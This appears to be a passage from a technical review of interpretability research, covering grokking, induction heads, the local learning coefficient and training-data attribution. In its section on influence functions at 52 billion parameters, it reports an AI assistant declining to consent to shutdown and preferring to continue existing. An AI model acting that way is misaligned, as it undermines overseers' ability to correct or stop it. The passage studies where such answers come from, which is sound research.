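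The method also requires researchers to know which ability to look for and to have examples of it, so it would miss an ability that nobody had thought to test. Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. The extra training might speed up a change that would have happened inside the model anyway, or it might bring out an ability that the model already had. Researchers can't tell which from scores alone, but they might be able to by comparing the model's internals before and after the extra training.

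### Whether the mechanism carries over

Induction heads are one mechanism that carries over from small models to large ones. A two-layer transformer completes "Aunt Sally" in the same two stages that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Haiku's heads also attend specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. Someone who studied only the two-layer model would understand the basic method but miss some of what the larger model's heads respond to.

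In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler rule based on word order, but the two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and a few scored 0% because they always used the word-order rule. Even a perfect explanation of a three-layer model would not describe either kind of six-layer model, and an explanation of one six-layer model could be wrong about another.

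This experiment compared behaviour but did not trace the circuits. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) has the same limitation. It followed several abilities needed to recall a sequence from earlier in the input. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired them at about the same loss, with a partial exception for the smallest. We would expect this if all the models were learning the same mechanism, but different mechanisms could also have formed at the same loss. Wang and colleagues saw differences between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which is a reason for caution about assuming a shared mechanism.

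### The complex-systems objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that searching for small mechanisms in large models is a mistake. They describe large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and produce behaviour that no component has by itself. They think AI researchers should start from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without following every molecule.

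They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, a far smaller model should have been enough. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They add that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and that promising methods have tended to disappoint. In one of their examples, a study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, the components found for a task worked less well after the format changed slightly. They recommend representation engineering, which they present partly as their own line of work. It involves finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then using those patterns to monitor or change the model.

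The point about compression is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model at once. Most mechanistic research tries to explain one behaviour at a time, and such an explanation doesn't have to replace the model. Size is still a serious problem, because many attribution graphs for a single prompt are too large to understand even after pruning.

Larger models aren't always harder to describe, however. In the grammar experiment, one rule predicts nearly everything that most of the six-layer models did on the test, while no simple rule describes the three-layer models. The larger models' behaviour was simple, but their internal mechanism could still be complicated.

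The worry about unusual cases applies at least as much to representation engineering. A single direction for honesty leaves out much detail, and an intervention that works on typical prompts may fail on a new kind of prompt. Even when the intervention works, it gives researchers only what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. Self-repair and overdetermination can both allow a model to survive the loss of a layer, so its survival is a weaker objection than it seems.

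A more basic problem with the contrast between small parts and higher-level patterns is that mechanistic researchers already use units larger than neurons, such as transcoder features and the variables of a causal abstraction. Schaeffer rejects the claim that the models have emergent properties in this sense. He told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that there is no evidence that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts. But his experiments measured outputs, so they can't show how the parts work together.

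### A causal account without a decisive part

A causal explanation could still be possible even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about emergence. Suppose a network has 101 neurons that are each either on or off, and it answers "yes" if at least 51 are on. If 70 are on, switching off any one of them leaves 69 and the answer is still "yes", so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

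The number of active neurons causes the answer. If the researcher reduces that number to 50, the answer becomes "no", whichever 50 remain active. A causal model with this number as its only variable correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on the neurons, even if nobody knows what any individual neuron does.

Now suppose that one neuron counts as 30 votes. With 50 neurons on, the total is 50 votes if the special neuron is off and 79 if it is on, so the same count can lead to either answer. The count is no longer a good causal variable, although it may still predict the answer on most ordinary inputs. To discover this, a researcher would have to turn on different sets of the same number of neurons and see whether the answer changes. A pattern found by representation engineering should have to pass the same kind of test.

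Choosing the right variable is harder in a neural network than in meteorology. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that mature sciences can assign many questions to a particular level, such as the cell or the molecule. In deep learning, it's often unclear whether to explain a behaviour by neurons, interactions between layers, the training data or the training process. He adds that several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour, so moving to a higher level does not solve the identifiability problem.

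There is some reason to think that useful higher-level variables exist. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes how coarse-graining, which means keeping broad patterns and discarding detail, can help a system handle new cases. If a network generalises by ignoring certain differences between inputs, an explanation that also ignores them can still be accurate. But a larger model may ignore other differences, so researchers would have to repeat the interventions on each new model before relying on a variable found in a smaller one.

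## Capabilities that form during training

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single network trains. These cases are easier to study than jumps between model sizes, because researchers can save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and follow the same neurons and attention heads across them. In two well-known cases, they traced an abrupt change to a mechanism.

### Grokking

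Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which here meant adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

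The finished network adds by rotation. It represents a number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$, with the identities

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\phi - \sin\theta\,\sin\phi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\,\sin\phi + \sin\theta\,\cos\phi$$

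and the output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high, so the network used five. For an answer that is 8 too large, the cosines are:

| Frequency $k$ | Right answer | Answer 8 too large |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
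| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Average | 1 | 0.28 |

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also found ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines of the sum. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and similar trigonometric features in a network that generates images.

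### Measuring progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they applied two measures to the checkpoints to see when it had formed. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its scores keep only the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the rotation algorithm works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the scores, so it measures how well the network performs without the algorithm.

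| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 (memorisation) | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 (circuit formation) | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 (cleanup) | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rotation algorithm had therefore been forming for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which hampered the general one. Training included weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay eventually removed the memorised solution. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

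During circuit formation, the network kept answering the training pairs correctly while the mechanism producing those answers changed. A surrogate built at epoch 1,400 to look up memorised answers would still have matched the network on every training pair at epoch 14,000, when the network was computing the answers by rotation. Checking the surrogate's fidelity on those pairs at each new checkpoint would not have revealed the change.

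Restricted and excluded loss also have a practical drawback, because computing them requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues tried a third measure that requires less knowledge, which is how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever those are. It rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to give much warning. The total size of the weights can be measured without knowing the algorithm, and it fell smoothly during circuit formation, but it doesn't show what the network is learning. None of these measures could predict when the jump would come.

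Looking for a few frequencies works only if the researcher chooses the right kind of frequency. Networks also grok modular multiplication, but their weights seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the usual Fourier transform, which suits addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Since $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the researchers relabelled numbers by their exponents, the weights again used only a few frequencies.

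### A different algorithm for the same sums

Another network trained on the same task may not use the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The ordinary kind used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. The other kind had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could not multiply the two inputs together. It also placed numbers on circles, but then took the average of the two points:

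$$\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The direction of this average gives the sum, and its length depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza because it works inside the circle, where each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. Its score for answer $c$ is

$$\big|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

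On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are different. There are no exact opposites modulo 59, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. The Clock network got every answer right with three.

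Someone who had read only about the Clock could easily have mistaken the Pizza network for a Clock network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, while the Pizza formula explained over 99%. Restricted loss probably can't distinguish the two algorithms, because it keeps only the parts of the scores that depend on the sum of the inputs, and averaging the Pizza formula over all pairs with the same sum leaves a multiple of the Clock formula. A better test is whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs.

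As Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the preferred algorithm switched sharply between Clock and Pizza. Some networks used neither. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because two different mechanisms can share a causal abstraction. But an abstraction that ignores the difference between the two inputs won't predict which pairs the Pizza network performs poorly on.

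### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The second case comes from ordinary language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. As in the "Aunt Sally" example, an induction head relies on an earlier attention head, which copies information about the previous token into each position. This takes two attention layers, so ordinary one-layer models can't form induction heads.

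Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, as how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference was below 0.15. In every model with more than one layer, it rose to about 0.4 in a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token.

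Induction heads formed in the same period of training, and the training loss curve showed a bump. Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after this period. The models became better at completing "Dursleys", which the text repeats. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

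Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Both appear in the same window | Correlational | Correlational |
| An architecture that makes induction heads easier to form shifts both | Interventional | Interventional, but weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | No experiment |
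| The same heads also translate and match abstract patterns | – | A few examples |
| The known mechanism should improve later predictions | Mechanistic | Mechanistic, but less certain |
| Measurements look alike at every size | – | Analogy with small models |

For the second line of evidence, they let each head mix a token's key (which helps decide where the head attends) with the previous token's key:

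$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The change performs the earlier head's function, so a single layer is enough. With this change, one-layer models learned in context, and deeper models did so sooner than without it.

The ablations are the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In large models, the evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that a model might learn to combine its layers in many ways at once, in which case induction heads would be one of several mechanisms that formed during the bump. They also noted that a constant in-context learning score after the bump doesn't mean the mechanism stayed the same.

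### What replaced induction heads in larger models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the claim in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by ablating heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used the more common meaning of in-context learning, in which a model answers a new question after seeing worked examples of the task (ten in this study). They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about which task the examples show.

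To find function-vector heads for a task such as giving the opposite of a word, researchers averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then patched this average into prompts whose example answers were shuffled, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function-vector heads hardly overlapped with induction heads, and in seven models no head was among the top 2% for both. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so ablating induction heads could remove some of the function-vector mechanism too.

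Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations of induction heads and function-vector heads, each time leaving the top heads of the other kind in place. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it seriously. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so an explanation based on small models would have overstated the importance of induction heads in larger ones.

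Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from using different measures. When the measure was the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Induction heads also remain important for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences and severely worsened the performance of a 3-billion-parameter model. Predicting such sequences is probably closer to copying than most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks are.

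Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training in seven models of the Pythia family. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. None changed in the other direction. An early explanation of one of these heads as an induction head could therefore have been badly out of date by the end of training.

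The heads may not have switched completely, because a head that does several things at once would also show a falling induction score. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, so induction heads may have caused the early improvement. Removing induction heads during training would test this, but Yin and Steinhardt left that to future work.

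### The local learning coefficient

The bump in the loss was easy to see, but connecting it to induction heads required a score for copying, which researchers designed after finding such heads in two-layer models. The local learning coefficient can be used without first knowing which mechanism to look for. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, and measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights.

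Near the trained weights, the settings whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For example, if a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the extra loss is $u^2 + v^2$, any change from zero raises the loss. The allowed region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the extra loss is $(u+v)^2$, the weights can change by equal and opposite amounts without affecting the loss. The allowed region is then a strip whose area is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. In general, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights if the data determine every weight, and lower if some combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss.

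Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network, so researchers sample it. They start at the trained weights $w^*$ and take many small steps, each combining a move towards lower loss, some random noise and a pull back towards $w^*$. The aim is to visit weights $w$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ sets how strongly loss counts, and $\gamma$ sets the pull. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate as

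$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

It is large if small displacements usually raise the loss a lot. The result depends on the settings. If the loss is a simple bowl, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

Steep directions contribute nearly ½ and flat ones nearly 0, but the contribution of those in between depends on $n\beta$ and $\gamma$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that if $n\beta$ is too small, the sampler can move to a different solution, and if it is large, the sampler moves less and the estimate becomes noisier. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the step size needed for numerical stability varied 300-fold across five experiments. *From Global to Local*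 (2025) tested several samplers on linear networks of up to about 100 million parameters, whose true coefficient is known, and found that samplers that adapt their steps to each weight did best.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reviews what the coefficient has detected. In small transformers, its changes marked stages of learning. A version that varies one component at a time separated attention heads by role in models whose mechanisms were already known. Researchers have since applied the coefficient or related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers. But at that scale they had no independently identified mechanism to check the estimates against.

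Ji and colleagues used interventions on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to identify 26 components, out of 144, that help it choose the right closing bracket. Removing the information about open brackets from the components that write it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size made little difference. They then measured every component at 154 checkpoints. The standard sampler for this measurement moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so they allowed only weight changes that left the predictions nearly unchanged.

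At the last checkpoint, components ranked in a fairly similar order by estimated coefficient and by the effect of ablation (a correlation of 0.64). To test whether the two also changed together during training, Ji and colleagues used a simpler quantity, the average steepness of the loss around a component's weights. Its changes had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating the same component. Most of this was a trend shared by the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when each component's steepness was compared with the typical ablation effect across all components. An estimate closer to the coefficient, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to each component. But it barely followed the growth of components in the bracket circuit (0.09), apparently because they grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained.

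Overdetermination is a problem here too, because the eight attention heads in the first layer could largely replace one another. Removing all of them did far more damage than the separate ablations suggested. The sum of their steepness tracked the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing them together (0.03).

The agreement at the last checkpoint also depended on the text. The correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. A change in the coefficient may help researchers decide when to look for a new mechanism, but they still need interventions to find out what the mechanism computes.

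## Approximating the effect of training data

A network's mechanisms form in response to its training data, so another way to explain a behaviour is to ask which data caused it. Answering this counterfactual question means working out what a model trained on trillions of tokens would have done without some of them.

The definitive way to measure the effect of a set of training documents is to remove them, train again and compare the two models. Retraining captures every consequence of the removal, including changes in what the model learns from the remaining data. But each set of documents needs its own training run, and large models are too expensive to train more than a few times. Two runs on identical data can also differ because of their random starting weights and data order, so researchers must either average over many runs or hold the randomness fixed.

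They therefore use a surrogate that predicts the result of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe it by giving each training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. If $f(w)$ is some output of the trained model, such as its loss on a test question, the surrogate is

$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

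with the slopes measured at the full dataset. This resembles LIME's linear fit around one input, except that the input is now the whole training set. The slope for an example is its influence.

### The influence function

Classical statistics has a formula for these slopes. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss over $n$ examples and $\theta^*$ the weights that minimise it. If example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the minimum moves to a point $\theta_\varepsilon$ where the gradient is again zero:

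$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_z(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_z(\theta^*) = 0$$

where the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of $L$. Solving for the movement of the weights and multiplying by the gradient of the output $\phi$ gives the influence function:

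$$\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_z$$

Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. For example, suppose the "model" $\theta$ is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which minimises the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ over the five numbers. The average is 4 and $H$ is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the average by $(4-10)/5 = -1.2$. The true change is −1.5. With thousands of numbers, the predicted and true changes would nearly agree.

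The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that $H$ has an inverse, and that the change is small. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the first two assumptions usually don't hold for neural networks. Developers rarely train networks to convergence, and many combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss, so $H$ has no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. This makes the formula computable, but the weights it estimates are closer to the trained ones than real retraining would produce.

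### Datamodels and their score

*Datamodels* (2022) takes the slopes from real training runs. Researchers train a model on many random subsets of the data, record an output each time, and fit a linear function of which examples were present:

$$g(S') = b + \sum_{i \in S'} \tau_i$$

Here $S'$ is the subset and $\tau_i$ is the score of example $i$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, these predictions almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models trained on each new subset. The method requires far too much computation for a large language model, but it led to a way of testing methods that require less.

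The linear datamodeling score, which *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) explains, starts from the scores that some method gives to individual examples. It adds them up to predict the output for each of several random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, then compares the predictions with real retraining:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \text{rank correlation between } g(S_1),\dots,g(S_m) \text{ and } f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)$$

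A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, but it could still have got the size of every effect wrong.

### Two copies of one example

Adding up scores can give badly wrong predictions when examples duplicate each other. Suppose the model $\theta x$, whose only weight starts at $\theta = 0$, learns from two copies, A and B, of an example with input 1 and output 1. The last column gives the predictions of a datamodel fitted to all four possible datasets.

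| Training data | Model's output for input 1 | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Removing either copy alone doesn't change the output, but removing both changes it from 1 to 0. This is overdetermination again, with training examples in place of attention heads.

The influence function also gives each copy a score of 0, but for a different reason. At $\theta = 1$ the model fits the example exactly, so the example's gradient is zero. It would be zero even if there were only one copy, whose removal would change the output completely. The datamodel gives each copy a score of ½, so it correctly predicts a drop of 1 when both are removed but wrongly predicts a drop of ½ when only one is. Its linear datamodeling score on these four datasets is still 0.82, so a datamodel can make this kind of error and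 score well.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions to models with at most about 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to a model with 52 billion, using EK-FAC, an approximation that splits the Hessian into blocks for separate layers and writes each block in terms of much smaller matrices.

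In one example, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages mostly shared short strings of words with this answer, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared a theme with it instead. In one, a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and in another, a man struggles to survive in a desert. Larger models also generalised more abstractly in other examples, but reversing the order of key phrases reduced influence to nearly zero.

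These findings are suggestive, but nobody checked them by retraining. Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with a quantity that describes small changes around the trained weights, and warned that such estimates poorly match the effect of actually removing training data. They also searched only part of the training data and analysed pretrained models, although the assistant's answer came from a fine-tuned one.

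### How accurate the estimates are

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the loose connection between changes in a model's weights and in its behaviour.

Ilyas and Engstrom then showed that the linear surrogate can be very accurate if its slopes are exact. They fixed the starting weights and data order and differentiated through every step of training, which avoids the Hessian formula. When they removed random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, the predicted and true losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, their method reached 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods.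 Much of the earlier failure therefore came from badly estimated slopes. But removing a random 1% is an easy test for a linear surrogate, since it would remove both copies of a duplicated example only about once in 10,000 tries. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect, and many standard training procedures must be modified to meet this condition.

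Exact derivatives through training take a lot of computation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that also follow the training steps but need less computation, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They left one example out of one update, repeated the rest of training, and compared the true effects with the estimates. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and true effects for the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

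| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. In tests on small image models, the estimates got worse when steps were larger and when more steps remained. This is a problem for pretraining, where an early example may be followed by hundreds of thousands of updates. The two language models had different data and training tasks, so the lower figures for Llama don't show that accuracy falls as models get larger.

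There is hardly any direct evidence for larger models. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) tested compressed gradients on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They considered retraining too expensive, so they measured agreement with EK-FAC instead. On GPT-2, where they could retrain, methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC's top 20 examples tended to have higher linear datamodeling scores (a correlation of 0.95). That supports using EK-FAC to compare compression methods, but agreement with EK-FAC can't reveal errors in EK-FAC itself.

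### Finding the data behind a fact

People often want to know where a model learned something, which is different from knowing what removing one document would do. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, only 45% of the 50 documents it ranked highest were right. On the same measures, TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

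Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the usual training loss. If a model assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, that token's gradient contains a factor of $1-p$, so it nearly vanishes when $p$ is close to 1. This happened to the two copies above. When they removed the factor and tested TRAK on a separate set of facts, deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining lowered accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% before the change. Still, a score near zero may be correct for one of 50 documents that contain the same fact, because the model would learn it from the other 49.

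Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For test items that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set. Up to 86% did for sentences such as "There are few cars", and at most 35% did for facts. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a simple word-matching search found the removed sentences perfectly.

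A low figure here doesn't always mean the method failed. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and most of the influential sentences for facts mentioned one of the two relevant names. Removing the sentences about each fact lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models must have relied partly on other text.

Estimates for single documents also poorly predict the effect of removing many at once. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt by Coalson and others to make a small Pythia model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising a small set of influential tokens during training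 cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Matlin and colleagues stress that removing data, reweighting it slightly and changing the overall mixture are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a claim about another.

### Linearized training and grokking

All these methods work best if training examples affect one another in the same way throughout training. That would be true if the network's output were a linear function of its weights:

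$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights. A small gradient step on example $x'$ would then change the output for $x$ in proportion to

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\,\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small gradient step on one example changes a network's output on another. Training is called lazy when the kernel stays nearly constant, but in real networks it can change a great deal. For example, if a network computes $uvx$ from an input $x$ with weights $u$ and $v$, the kernel for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $(u^2+v^2)\,xx'$. When both weights grow from 0.1 to 1, the same error on the same example has 100 times as much effect on the output.

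*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking as a departure from lazy training. The network first fits the data using its initial features, much as a linear model would, and only later learns new features that generalise. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives the same two phases mathematically, with weight decay as a factor that can trigger or speed up the change. An influence score measured while a network is memorising sums would therefore be a poor measure of how those sums later help it learn the rotation algorithm. Grosse and colleagues expected their own method to miss changes of this kind.

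### Influence that changes between stages

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measure influence separately at each checkpoint. They sample many sets of weights near the checkpoint, as researchers do to estimate the local learning coefficient, and calculate how the losses on two examples vary together. If the losses tend to fall together, giving one example more weight in training should lower the loss on the other. The method doesn't require inverting the Hessian, and the checkpoint doesn't have to be at a minimum of the loss.

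Suppose the samples are split between an old solution and a new one, with a share $\pi$ in the new one. The covariance of the two losses is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \text{average covariance within each solution} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in average loss on example $i$ between the solutions. If the new solution lowers both losses by 1.5, the last term is 0.56 when the split is even and only 0.02 when 99% of the samples are in the new solution. Influence can therefore peak during a transition. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative, and helpful examples can become harmful.

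Lee and colleagues saw both effects in a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants. It then hindered learning "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. Leaving an example out for a short period did the most damage when its estimated influence peaked.

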